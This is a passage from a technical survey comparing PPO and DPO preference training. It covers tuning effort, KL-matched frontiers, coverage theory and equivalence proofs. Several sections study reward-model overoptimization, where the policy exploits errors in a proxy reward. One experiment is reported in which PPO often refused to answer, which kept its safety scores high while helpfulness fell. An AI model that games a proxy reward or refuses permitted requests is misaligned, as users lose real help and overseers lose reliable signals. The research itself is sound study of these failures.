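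The remaining difference between PPO and online DPO doesn't consistently favor either method. PPO led by about 4 points in both *REBEL* comparisons and did best with fresh samples in the smaller summarization experiment by Noukhovitch and colleagues. Online DPO led by about 4 points in their larger chatbot experiment, although the reward model scored both methods similarly. Noukhovitch and colleagues attribute PPO's lower win rate to unstable training and the difficulty of finding good settings. Length may also have contributed, because online DPO's answers averaged 286 tokens and PPO's 220, and GPT-4o may have favored the longer ones.

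The evidence on drift is mixed too. Wu and colleagues found that online DPO scored lower than PPO on the proxy reward model at the same KL. Noukhovitch and colleagues found the opposite when training on samples from slightly older versions of the model, but they measured drift by perplexity instead of KL, and quality by a gold model instead of the proxy.

PPO samples fresh responses, but its reward model normally learns from a fixed set and becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) corrects the reward model for this shift with importance weights and then continues PPO. On summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, this gave a better trade-off between KL and reward, and a higher peak gold score, than PPO did at any KL penalty tested. These experiments used one random seed each,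 but they suggest that a mismatch between policy and data also limits PPO, through its reward model.

The same paper reports an exception to the general advantage of online training. With little preference data, offline DPO and WPO (a variant that reweights pairs by their probability under the current policy) outperformed the online methods, which did better only when there was more data. A reward model trained on too few pairs labels fresh samples unreliably, and generating more samples doesn't make the labels more reliable.

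## How much of each result is due to tuning effort?

Noukhovitch and colleagues thought PPO lost to online DPO in their chatbot experiment partly because good settings for PPO were hard to find. A similar doubt applies to every comparison of the two methods, because a frontier shows only the best policies that researchers managed to train. Those policies depend on how many settings the researchers tried and how well they implemented each method.

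### How tuning distorts a frontier

Trying more settings raises a method's frontier even if no setting is better than the others. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores at a given KL have a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. On average, the best of 3 runs will beat the typical run by 1.7 points, and the best of 20 will beat it by 3.7. A researcher who runs one method 20 times and the other 3 times should therefore expect the first to look 2 points better.

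Part of this bonus is the measurement error that also inflates peak scores. Another part comes from lucky random seeds. The part due to seeds remains when the policy is rescored on new prompts, because the policy is actually better, but retraining the same setting with new seeds removes it. Errors in KL also add to the bonus, because a policy with an underestimated KL appears to lie above the curve while quality is still rising.

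Pooling settings can also hide a decline. If the hypothetical methods A and B, which peaked at KL 20 and KL 7.4, were two settings of one method, the frontier would take the better score at each KL. It would rise to 1.79 at KL 20 and still be at 1.54 at KL 50. The frontier wouldn't show that a developer who had chosen setting B would see the score fall from 1.63 at its peak to 0.19 at KL 50.

A sweep with gaps can miss a peak. For example, method A scores 1.35 at KL 3 and 1.40 at KL 60. A researcher with policies at only those two points might infer slow improvement, although the score rose to 1.79 in between and then fell by 0.39.

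Finally, an unstable method can look overoptimized, because its gold score may also fall as KL grows. The researcher therefore has to check the proxy score. If that falls too, the optimizer is failing to increase the proxy score, and the result is little evidence about errors in the proxy.

### The 22 runs behind the sentiment frontier

In their 2023 sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues made 22 training runs across all methods. They tested three versions of PPO, one with the learned reward and two with the true reward. The KL targets for PPO were 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. They ran DPO with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The remaining runs tested two simpler baselines. If each PPO version used all four KL targets, PPO had 12 of the 22 runs and DPO had 4.

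DPO's lead therefore doesn't come from having more runs. Rafailov and colleagues also put more work into PPO. They normalized its rewards, tuned its other settings further, and used 1,024 samples per step, while they describe DPO as needing almost no tuning.

An equal number of runs isn't equal tuning, because PPO has more settings that can go wrong. It trains a second network to estimate expected scores, with its own learning rate, and its results depend on how it computes and clips its updates. Four runs that vary only the KL target leave most of these settings untested. The runs on the true reward showed that PPO's shortfall came from its optimization, which better tuning can fix. The 2023 frontier is therefore good evidence about that implementation of PPO but weaker evidence about PPO in general.

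The sweep also had no target above 12 nats, so it did little to push PPO past a peak and was unlikely to reveal a decline.

Checkpoint spacing also differed. If a step means one batch for both methods, PPO had seen 102,400 samples by its first checkpoint at step 100, while DPO had seen 6,400 pairs after 100 steps at its default batch size of 64. PPO's frontier may therefore have few points at low KL.

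Rafailov and colleagues mention repeated seeds only for a supervised baseline, so we can't put a confidence interval on the size of DPO's lead. Luck is unlikely to explain all of the lead, though, because DPO was ahead at every KL.

### A sweep of offline settings against one online setting

Tang and colleagues ran online IPO in a single configuration, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, β of 0.1 and 4,000 steps. For offline IPO they used up to 18 settings, combining three learning rates (3×10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 3×10⁻⁵), three values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 1), and either 4,000 or 20,000 steps. The longest offline runs used 640,000 pairs, counting repeats, five times as many as an online run.

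Offline training had more chances to produce a high score, which should raise its peak. Online training still reached a higher peak on all four datasets, which makes that result more convincing. But the plots show every checkpoint, and the offline checkpoints include some from poor settings that no developer would choose. Comparing the middles of the two clouds of points therefore overstates the gap.

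The online configuration had a different advantage on the OpenAI summarization task, because it came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on that task. Tang and colleagues did no further tuning for the other three datasets, and the gap between peaks was also large on one of them, the helpfulness dialogues, so earlier tuning can't fully explain the gap.

The offline sweep also included no β below 0.1, the value used online. If offline IPO works best with a smaller β, the sweep did not test it.

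For the comparison across model sizes, Tang and colleagues defined the best possible performance as the 90th percentile over all experiments with a method. Unlike a maximum, a percentile doesn't keep rising as runs are added, but it falls when the sweep includes more bad settings. If only one of 18 offline settings worked well, the 90th percentile might not reflect it. The reported gaps between online and offline training at each size may therefore be too large.

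Tang and colleagues describe no test or repeated seeds to support their claim that the overall gap is statistically significant.

### PPO before and after tuning

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, measured how much tuning changes PPO. They added three techniques to a standard implementation, one after another:

- Advantage normalization puts the advantages in each batch on a common scale. An advantage is how much better a response did than the second network expected.
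- Larger batches, 512 responses by default instead of 64, make each update less noisy.
- A moving-average reference slowly follows the policy during training. PPO then measures its KL penalty against this moving model instead of the fixed supervised one.

They tested these on Anthropic's dialogue dataset with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on APPS, a set of programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter model. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogues. For APPS, the table gives the share of problems the model solved with at least one of five programs.

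| Model | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Standard PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
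| Offline DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – |

On code, tuning reversed the ranking of PPO and iterative DPO. Standard PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the supervised model it started from, and did much worse than iterative DPO. With all three techniques, PPO beat both. Instability explains the initial drop better than overoptimization does, because techniques that steady PPO's updates fixed it and PPO had no learned reward model to exploit. Its reward was whether a program passed its tests, which Xu and colleagues consider nearly perfect feedback.

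On dialogue, standard PPO already led offline DPO by 0.095, and the three techniques together added only 0.012. PPO's lead there must come from something else, such as fresh samples or settings that all the PPO runs shared.

The gap is smaller on other measures of the dialogue models. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answer 42 times and offline DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. PPO won 57% of comparisons against the preferred responses in the dataset, and DPO won 55%.

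The tuning effort also favored PPO. Xu and colleagues trained PPO for five passes through the dialogue data and kept the checkpoint that scored highest on validation data. They trained DPO for two passes at a fixed learning rate and tuned its batch size, but they don't describe selecting a checkpoint. Keeping the best checkpoint protects PPO from overoptimization, so its final score can't show how far quality would have fallen without checkpoint selection.

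CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, gave the most lopsided result. With 10 submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts per problem, PPO solved 22.4% of the test problems, the supervised model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and offline DPO none. The offline DPO model had started to write meaningless code. It learned from correct and incorrect programs in the dataset, while PPO learned from tests of its own programs. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both tuning and the source of the responses and labels.

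### Choosing the data is tuning too

Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful response as preferred when both were safe, and the safer response otherwise. They then removed pairs with two unsafe responses, followed by pairs with two safe ones. They measured helpfulness relative to a public model trained on the same dataset.

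| Training pairs | PPO: safe responses | PPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe responses | DPO: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 99.5% | 1.69 | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Without unsafe–unsafe pairs | 92.6% | 5.88 | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Also without safe–safe pairs | 94.9% | −8.04 | 95.8% | −2.86 |

PPO was better than DPO on both measures in the first two rows and worse on both in the last. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that helpfulness dropped because, without the safe pairs, the reward model had learned only about safety, and PPO often refused to answer, which is always safe.

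For this model, the paper mainly compares PPO trained on all pairs with DPO trained on the fully filtered pairs, and concludes that PPO's responses are more helpful. That conclusion depends on choosing different data for each method. The evidence still favors PPO overall, because DPO's starting model had received extra supervised training on safe responses, and when PPO started from the same model, its helpfulness rose to 4.47 with 99.6% of responses safe. But filtering changed DPO's safety rate by 24 points, which is more than most differences between algorithms.

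Xu and colleagues report no KL for any of these models. The KL is especially hard to guess for the models trained with a moving-average reference, because the penalty no longer holds the policy near the supervised model. Some of the improvement from using that reference could come from allowing a larger KL. Their study shows which method scored better after tuning, but not which degrades more at equal KL.

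### A small gap between algorithms, a large one between datasets

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the methods over a wider range of data. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open chatbot model, with DPO and PPO on the same pairs from five datasets, using up to 60,908 pairs from each. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks, grouped by skill.

PPO had the higher average on every dataset, by 0.1 to 1.2 points. The mean lead of 0.7 points was statistically significant in a paired t-test. Ivison and colleagues summarize PPO's advantage as up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains.

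PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point lead in safety came almost entirely from one dataset, a collection of votes from Chatbot Arena. On that dataset, PPO scored 79.4 in safety and DPO scored 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores differed by less than a point.

The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. That 9.5-point range is more than ten times PPO's average lead over DPO. The best data improved instruction following and truthfulness by at least about 8 points over the supervised model.

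PPO also has more parts to tune. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the overall average from 62.2 to 62.8, almost as much as the average gap between the algorithms. In a version based on Llama 3, adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9. A careful developer can use these options to get better results from PPO, but picking the best of many runs can also inflate its score.

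Ivison and colleagues do report one result on overoptimization. As they kept training against the reward model, scores continued to improve on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers. Scores fell on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. Whether the run appears overoptimized therefore depends on which benchmark is used as the gold measure.

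The comparison of the algorithms uses benchmark scores without matching KL. Like the work by Xu and colleagues, it is evidence about the best scores developers can reach, not about how much quality each method loses at a given KL.

### What β controls

An even sweep over β doesn't produce an even sweep over KL. If rewards under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the policy that exactly solves the KL-regularized objective has

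$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}$$

Halving β therefore quadruples the KL. With σ = 1, the four values of β in the 2023 sentiment experiment correspond to KLs of 0.02, 0.5, 50 and 200 nats. None lies between 0.5 and 50, the range that matters most for a comparison with PPO at KL targets of 3 to 12. Real runs stop short of this ideal, and their intermediate checkpoints can fill the gap. But a checkpoint at KL 5 from a run with β = 0.1 is only partly trained, and may not be as good as a fully trained policy at the same KL.

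Xu and colleagues varied β on the dialogue task:

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |

DPO has no entry at β = 0 because its loss is then the same for every policy. On APPS, with a 13-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 13.0% to 15.1% of problems on average across the values of β, and DPO solved 12.0% to 12.6%. PPO was more sensitive to β, but its worst score was above DPO's best, so a poor choice of β doesn't explain DPO's lower scores in these experiments. The learning rate might, since Xu and colleagues did not vary it for DPO.

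PPO did nearly as well with no KL penalty as with its default setting. Checkpoint selection may explain this, since picking the best checkpoint can substitute for a penalty that keeps the policy from drifting too far.

Rankings of direct alignment losses also depend on β. IPO's apparent advantage over DPO and SLiC came from a comparison at equal β and may largely disappear when β is tuned separately for each loss. The title of *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) suggests a similar view. Showing that one direct alignment loss resists overoptimization better than another requires sweeping β separately for each and plotting the results against measured KL.

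### What a fair comparison would require

A fair comparison of PPO and offline DPO would start both from the same reference policy and give both the same preference pairs. It would train PPO's reward model only on those pairs and count any tuning of that model toward PPO's search budget.

The researchers would fix the search ranges and the number of runs before seeing any results. Equal numbers of runs favor DPO, which has fewer settings to tune, and equal compute favors it further, because each DPO run uses less compute. No single definition of an equal budget is neutral. One solution is to draw random subsets of 5, 10 and 20 runs from each method's sweep and plot a frontier for each size. This would show whether one method leads at every budget or only after a long search.

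The sweep also has to cover the same KL range for both methods, with similar numbers of policies near each KL level and some runs well past both peaks. For PPO, that probably requires runs with little or no KL penalty.

The researchers would need to choose each method's setting on a validation set, then train with that setting again using new seeds and score the new runs on a test set with different prompts. They would report every checkpoint from the new runs, including those after the peak, because reporting only the best one would hide the decline that the experiment is supposed to measure.

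More seeds let an experiment detect smaller gaps. If win rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 95% interval for the difference between two methods is about ±4.5 points with three seeds each, ±2.9 with five and ±1.9 with ten. With that much variation, the 9-point gap between PPO and offline DPO at nearly equal KL in *REBEL* is too large for seeds to explain, while PPO's lead of about 4 points over iterative DPO is close to the limit of what three seeds can detect. The intervals should also account for the choice of prompts, and should be reported for the KL at each peak and the decline after it as well as for the scores.

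To separate overoptimization from instability, the researchers would record the proxy score throughout training or, for DPO, the loss on the preference pairs. A second, independent judge would help show whether a decline depends on the gold measure.

With 20 settings per method and five new seeds for each chosen setting, the experiment would take 50 training runs. That is about twice as many as in the 2023 sentiment experiment, but fewer than the 63 combinations of model size, loss and β in the 2024 study of direct alignment.

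## When does theory predict that the two methods will differ?

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.45 each, and y₃ a probability of 0.10. The dataset contains two comparisons. One person preferred y₁ to y₂, and another preferred y₂ to y₁. Nobody has rated y₃.

The DPO loss depends only on how the ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s has changed from the reference policy, and here it is lowest when that ratio stays the same. The reference policy therefore minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that gives y₁ and y₂ 5% each and y₃ 90%. The loss stays at its minimum as y₃'s probability approaches 100% and the KL approaches log(1/0.10), or 2.3 nats.

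A reward model trained on the same comparisons gives y₁ and y₂ equal scores. Its score for y₃ depends on how it generalizes, and KL-regularized RL has exactly one solution for each possible score:

| Score of y₃ compared with y₁ and y₂ | Probability of y₃ after RL | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10% | 0 |
| Higher by β | 23% | 0.07 |
| Higher by 5β | 94% | 1.96 |

If y₃ is a bad response, DPO can shift probability toward it because the DPO loss does nothing to prevent this. RL does so only if the reward model overrates y₃, and the KL penalty limits the size of the shift.

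In this example, the methods differ in how much KL they use and why, but not in quality at equal KL. As long as y₁ and y₂ remain equally likely, any KL above about 0.1 nats determines the probability of y₃, so a DPO policy and an RL policy that have both moved 1.96 nats are the same policy.

### Coverage of the possible responses

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analyze this difference in terms of coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent those a trained policy might produce. They define two conditions:

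- *Global coverage* requires a constant C such that no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. Since a policy could always give the same response, the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C.
- *Local coverage* requires such a limit only for policies within a given KL of the reference policy.

C is 10 in the three-response example but enormous for a language model. A 50-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 1% has a total probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so no realistic dataset could cover it.

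Song and colleagues prove that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy, while local coverage is enough for RL with a learned reward model. They assume that the reference policy generated the training responses, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the true reward is bounded.

The reason the requirements differ is clearer if the reference probability of y₃ is reduced to one in a million. A dataset sampled from the reference policy would then almost never contain y₃. The DPO loss still allows the policy to put all its probability on y₃, now at a KL of 13.8 nats, and this KL grows without limit as the reference probability shrinks. An RL policy whose reward model overrates y₃ by 5β gives it a probability of only about 0.015%.

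The exact RL solution must score at least as well on the KL-regularized objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. So β times the solution's KL from the reference policy can't exceed its gain in predicted reward. For example, if the reward model's scores span a range of 5 and β is 0.5, the KL can be at most 10 nats. DPO doesn't guarantee that the policy it trains will stay within this bound.

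Xu and colleagues had already constructed a case in which the DPO policy produces a response that the RL policy never produces. Song and colleagues object that this case requires noiseless preferences and arbitrarily large errors in DPO's implicit reward. Their own result requires neither.

A limit on KL doesn't guarantee good coverage either, because KL is an average and doesn't tightly limit how much more likely any single response can become. At a KL of 5 nats, a policy can give 10% of its probability to a response it has made about e⁵⁰ times more likely. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the limit in the local condition is reasonably small.

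Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, argue that RL and DPO share the weakness of treating the estimated reward as if it were correct. If one response scores slightly higher than another but its score is far less certain, both methods still favor it. A method that discounts uncertain rewards can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies poorly. Local coverage is a stronger condition because it requires the data to cover every policy within the KL budget, good or bad. Methods designed to need only the weaker condition include χ²PO, DPO with an added supervised loss, and PEPO, which Barla and colleagues propose.

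Song and colleagues tested their explanation with HyPO, which applies the DPO loss to the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the policy. On the TL;DR summarization task, HyPO had a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO and a lower KL from the reference policy. This supports the claim that DPO increases KL on responses outside its data without making its responses better. Because the two methods had different KLs, the result doesn't show how much better HyPO would be at the same KL.

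Offline training often lowers the probability of the preferred responses, which is usually taken as a symptom of overoptimization but does not prove it. Song and colleagues also show that this drop can be desirable when every response in the dataset is mediocre, because the model may generalize from the pairs and move probability to better responses that nobody has rated. If the model cannot generalize in this way, DPO can raise the probability of bad responses instead.

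### The argument that the methods should be equivalent

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* starts from the opposite intuition, that fresh samples labeled by a reward model carry no new information about human preferences. The data-processing inequality from information theory states that processing data can't add information about its source. Training a reward model can therefore lose information about what people prefer but can't add any, and generating more responses can't restore what was lost.

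With a reward model and unlimited computation, one could calculate the optimal policy directly, without drawing fresh samples from the current policy.

The paper proves a formal version of this intuition. Any policy defines a reward function through the log-probabilities it gives to responses. If the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions, then RL and DPO have the same set of solutions. The theorem assumes exact optimization, matching regularization strength, and a policy flexible enough to represent the unrestricted optimum, but it assumes nothing about coverage.

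This result and the coverage result both hold in the three-response example, though they appear to conflict. The comparisons require y₁ and y₂ to have equal rewards but don't constrain the reward of y₃. Each reward for y₃ gives a different RL policy, and together these policies are exactly the ones that minimize the DPO loss. RL and DPO therefore have the same set of solutions, but training can lead them to different ones. If the reward model's scores are bounded, RL's set no longer includes the policies that put almost all probability on y₃.

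Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the equivalence needs a further condition. For every training pair, they require

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} \;>\; -\,\frac{r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

where r* is the true reward. The reference policy, in other words, must not favor the losing response too strongly. Suppose it makes the loser 50 times as likely as the winner, and the true rewards differ by 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal RL policy improves the winner's odds by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the loser is still almost 7 times as likely. At β = 0.1, the winner becomes far more likely.

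Yang and colleagues warn that DPO can settle in a region where its loss has fallen but the policy still gives the losing response a higher probability than the preferred one. This is a problem for a developer who expects every preferred response to become the more likely one, but it doesn't distinguish DPO from RL. The exact RL solution can also favor the losing response, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and it does so in the example at β = 0.5.

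Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, derive the equivalence without this condition. Reversing the substitution that produced the DPO loss recovers the reward model's loss, so the best DPO policy is the RL policy for the best-fitting reward, whichever response the reference policy favored. The "if and only if" in Yang and colleagues' theorem is therefore too strong, because the two objectives share a solution even when the condition fails.

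Their experiments don't test the equivalence either. They added a margin to the DPO loss to push the policy toward each preferred response, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, up from 28.9% with DPO. This is evidence that the margin helps, but the comparison doesn't include a policy trained with RL or any measurement of KL.

### Spending a KL budget when people disagree

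Gölz and colleagues also study what happens at equal KL when users want different things. They define *distortion* as the highest average utility that any policy within a KL budget could achieve, divided by the average utility that a given method achieves with the same budget. A distortion of 2 means that users get, on average, half the utility that was possible.

In this model, each user assigns each response their own utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses according to a Bradley-Terry model with sharpness s. At s = 4.6, a user picks a response with utility 0 over one with utility 1 1% of the time. Reward-model RL and DPO both fit a single reward to all users' choices. They are equivalent in this setting, so they have the same distortion at every KL budget.

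The shared reward can serve people badly even with unlimited comparisons. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, a, b and c:

- Almost all users give c a utility of 1, a a utility of 1/s, and b a utility of 0.
- A small minority gives b a utility of 1 and the other two 0.
- Almost every comparison in the dataset involves c.
- The reference policy almost always produces a or b, with equal probability.

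Both a and b usually lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does because a minority of users like b very much. The reward model therefore scores b above a. Moving toward c would use too much KL because the reference policy almost never produces it. Moving all the probability from a to b uses only log 2, about 0.7 nats, and both RL and DPO do this, although a is better for the average user.

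The worst-case distortion of both methods grows at least exponentially in s. If the minority's size is set as in the proof, it is 6.3% of users at s = 5. Response a then has an average utility of 0.187 and b has 0.063, a ratio of about 3. At s = 10, the minority is 0.045% of users and the ratio is about 220.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does much better in the worst case. It looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average over users, against every other policy within the KL budget. Its distortion is never more than

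$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 2.3 at s = 4.6. No method can guarantee less if each user provides only one comparison.

The exponential result depends on comparisons that cover responses very different from those the reference policy produces, as can happen with public preference data. It is still unknown whether RL and DPO do as badly when the reference policy generates the training responses. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time and gives each response its own score, so it leaves out generalization errors. Within those limits, it predicts that PPO and DPO lose the same amount at equal KL.

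### When one model is weaker than the other

The equivalence results require both the policy and the reward model to be flexible enough. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyze what happens when one or both are not. They measure performance as the average true reward minus β times the KL, and at first they assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimization.

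| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | RL and DPO both reach the optimum |
| Yes | No | RL is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No, but both can represent the same rewards | RL and DPO are equal |
| No | No, and one is more flexible | Either can win |

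A small example shows why a limited policy hurts DPO. The reference policy gives four responses, A, B, C and D, equal probability. Their true rewards are 0, 0, 9 and 2, and β is 1. The policy is too simple to distinguish A, B and C, so it can only shift probability between D and the other three as a group.

D beats each of A and B 88% of the time but almost never beats C, so it wins 59% of its comparisons. DPO therefore raises D's probability from 25% to 32%. RL with an accurate reward model lowers it to 11%, because D's reward of 2 is below the group's average of 3. The average true reward is 2.75 under the reference policy, 2.68 after DPO and 2.89 after RL.

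This difference remains at equal KL. The DPO policy has a KL of only 0.013 nats, and an RL policy with a heavier penalty and the same KL has an average reward of 2.82. With an exact reward model, RL finds the best policy available to the model at the KL it reaches, so no DPO policy at the same KL can do better.

Fresh samples wouldn't help DPO here. The policy always produces A, B and C equally often, no matter how training changes it, so D is still compared with the same alternatives and still wins 59% of the time. Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases online DPO can't close the gap that a weak policy creates.

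They also prove that online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RL when the policy and reward model are equally limited. But the proof assumes that online DPO gets fresh labels that follow the true preferences. In most experiments, the labels come from a learned reward model instead, so online DPO doesn't get this new information.

To check these predictions, Shi and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large on a safety dataset, using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. The results matched the predictions when only one model was weak. When both were weak, the researchers found a gap, which they attribute to the reward model being too weak. These tests compared RL with online DPO, used a simpler RL algorithm than PPO, and did not hold KL equal between the methods.

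### Why a reward may be easier to learn than a policy

With limited data, RL and DPO can differ even if both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two tokens. The reward for the first token is sparse, meaning that it depends on only k of d features, where k is much smaller than d. A reward model can learn to use just those k features. A DPO policy has to choose the first token based on both that token's reward and the rewards of the second tokens likely to follow it, and this combination can depend on all d features.

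With n comparisons, the reward model's estimation error is at most of order √(k log d / n), and the DPO policy's error is at least of order d/n. Ignoring constants, if k is 10 and d is 10,000, the reward model needs about 92 comparisons to reduce its error to around 1, while DPO needs about 10,000.

The bound for DPO shrinks faster as n grows, so beyond roughly a million comparisons in this example, the two formulas no longer guarantee that reward learning does better. The proof also assumes that both methods already have the correct weights for the second token, and it uses a reward estimator designed to exploit sparsity, which is not how developers usually train reward models.

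In Shi and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, which used 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, reward models did better than DPO's implicit rewards as data became scarcer. But *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reported that offline DPO produced better policies than online methods when preference data was scarce. A reward model can predict preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward and still have errors that RL will exploit.

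*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses a broader version of the same idea to explain why online training outperforms offline training even though it adds no information. It proposes that many tasks have a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. For example, it is easier to recognize that a summary leaves out the main point than to write one that includes it.

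If so, a reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for judging responses from a modest number of pairs. RL then considers only policies that are optimal for such simple rules. Offline DPO searches among all policies that fit the pairs, including many that don't correspond to any simple rule, so it needs more data to find a good one. The reward model doesn't have to be a smaller network, because large neural networks also tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones.

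### Testing the generation-verification gap

In its experiments, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares offline DPO with online DPO, not PPO. Each online round samples 25 summaries per prompt, ranks them with the reward model, and trains on the highest- and lowest-ranked ones. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 49.7% with offline DPO, 56.1% with online DPO, and 59.3% with an online round after offline DPO.

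The researchers then tested several other explanations for the gap:

- Extra samples might make optimization easier. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6%.
- Reward models might benefit more from varied data. The researchers replaced the human dataset with pairs written entirely by the reference policy and labeled by GPT-4o. An online round still improved offline DPO from 56.8% to 65.2%.
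- Reward models might generalize better to new responses. They did, but they also fit held-out human choices better, giving them an average likelihood of 0.593 compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward. The paper treats this as something that still needs explaining.

It also considers Song and colleagues' explanation that offline methods fail to keep the policy near the reference policy. One objection is that adding a KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap. Another is that online and offline DPO performed differently in these experiments despite using the same regularization. The second objection is weak, because Song and colleagues argue that the same regularization works differently depending on which responses it is applied to.

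To show that judging summaries is simpler than writing them, the researchers varied the size of the reward model in best-of-n sampling. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one of equal size, and a larger one was not clearly better. They tested only up to n = 25, a KL of about 2.3 nats. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models help mainly by delaying the decline, an effect that probably wouldn't show up with so little optimization.

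In their main test of the hypothesis, the researchers removed the gap between judging and writing in two ways and checked whether the online advantage disappeared.

In one experiment, the model wrote two-word summaries, a much simpler writing task. GPT-4o supplied the training pairs and judged the results. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and an online round raised this to 23.2%. The low win rates don't explain the small gain, because even on the log-odds scale it was only about a fifth of the gain for full-length summaries.

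The other experiment made judging harder by scoring each summary on its ROUGE-L overlap with a human summary that the model could not see. Judging then requires knowing roughly what the hidden summary contains, and anyone who knew that could write it out. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and an online round lowered this to 0.352. A second offline pass reached 0.358.

Both results match the hypothesis, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so the training pairs cover more of what the policy might write, and coverage theory therefore also predicts a smaller online advantage. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the score depends on text hidden from the reward model, so the reward model can't learn it very accurately. The resulting poor labels would make fresh samples less useful even if simplicity played no role.

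The hypothesis also doesn't explain why Tang and colleagues got worse policies when they shuffled the batches from an online run. The shuffled pairs had the same labels from the same proxy, so they still reflected any simple rule the proxy had learned. A good reward model may be necessary for the online advantage, but training also has to turn its scores into a good policy, and fresh samples seem to help with that.

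### Which predictions apply at equal KL?

Most of these predictions concern final performance or a combination of reward and KL, and experiments have tested them only in part.

| Prediction | What it concerns | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| With poor coverage, DPO can drift without limit, but KL-regularized RL can't | KL used, and reward minus β times KL | HyPO had a lower KL and a higher win rate than DPO |
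| Equally flexible models, exact optimization and matching regularization give the same solutions | Final policy, and therefore also quality at equal KL | Online DPO beat offline DPO with closely matched models |
| A weak policy favors RL, and a weak reward model favors DPO | Reward minus β times KL; with an exact reward model, also reward at equal KL | Small GPT-2 experiments against online DPO, without matched KL |
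| Sparse rewards favor learning a reward model | Error in the estimated reward | GPT-2 experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs |
| The online advantage shrinks without a generation-verification gap | Final performance | Two summarization experiments with online and offline DPO |
| When users disagree, RL and DPO have the same distortion | Average utility at equal KL | Mathematical proof only |

The equivalence results predict no gap at equal KL, yet in *REBEL* PPO's win rate was 9 points higher than offline DPO's when both had a KL of about 29 nats. At least one of the assumptions behind those results must fail in that experiment. Limited data, limited models and incomplete optimization could each be responsible, and comparing two finished policies can't separate their effects.

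## What does each result imply for choosing a method?

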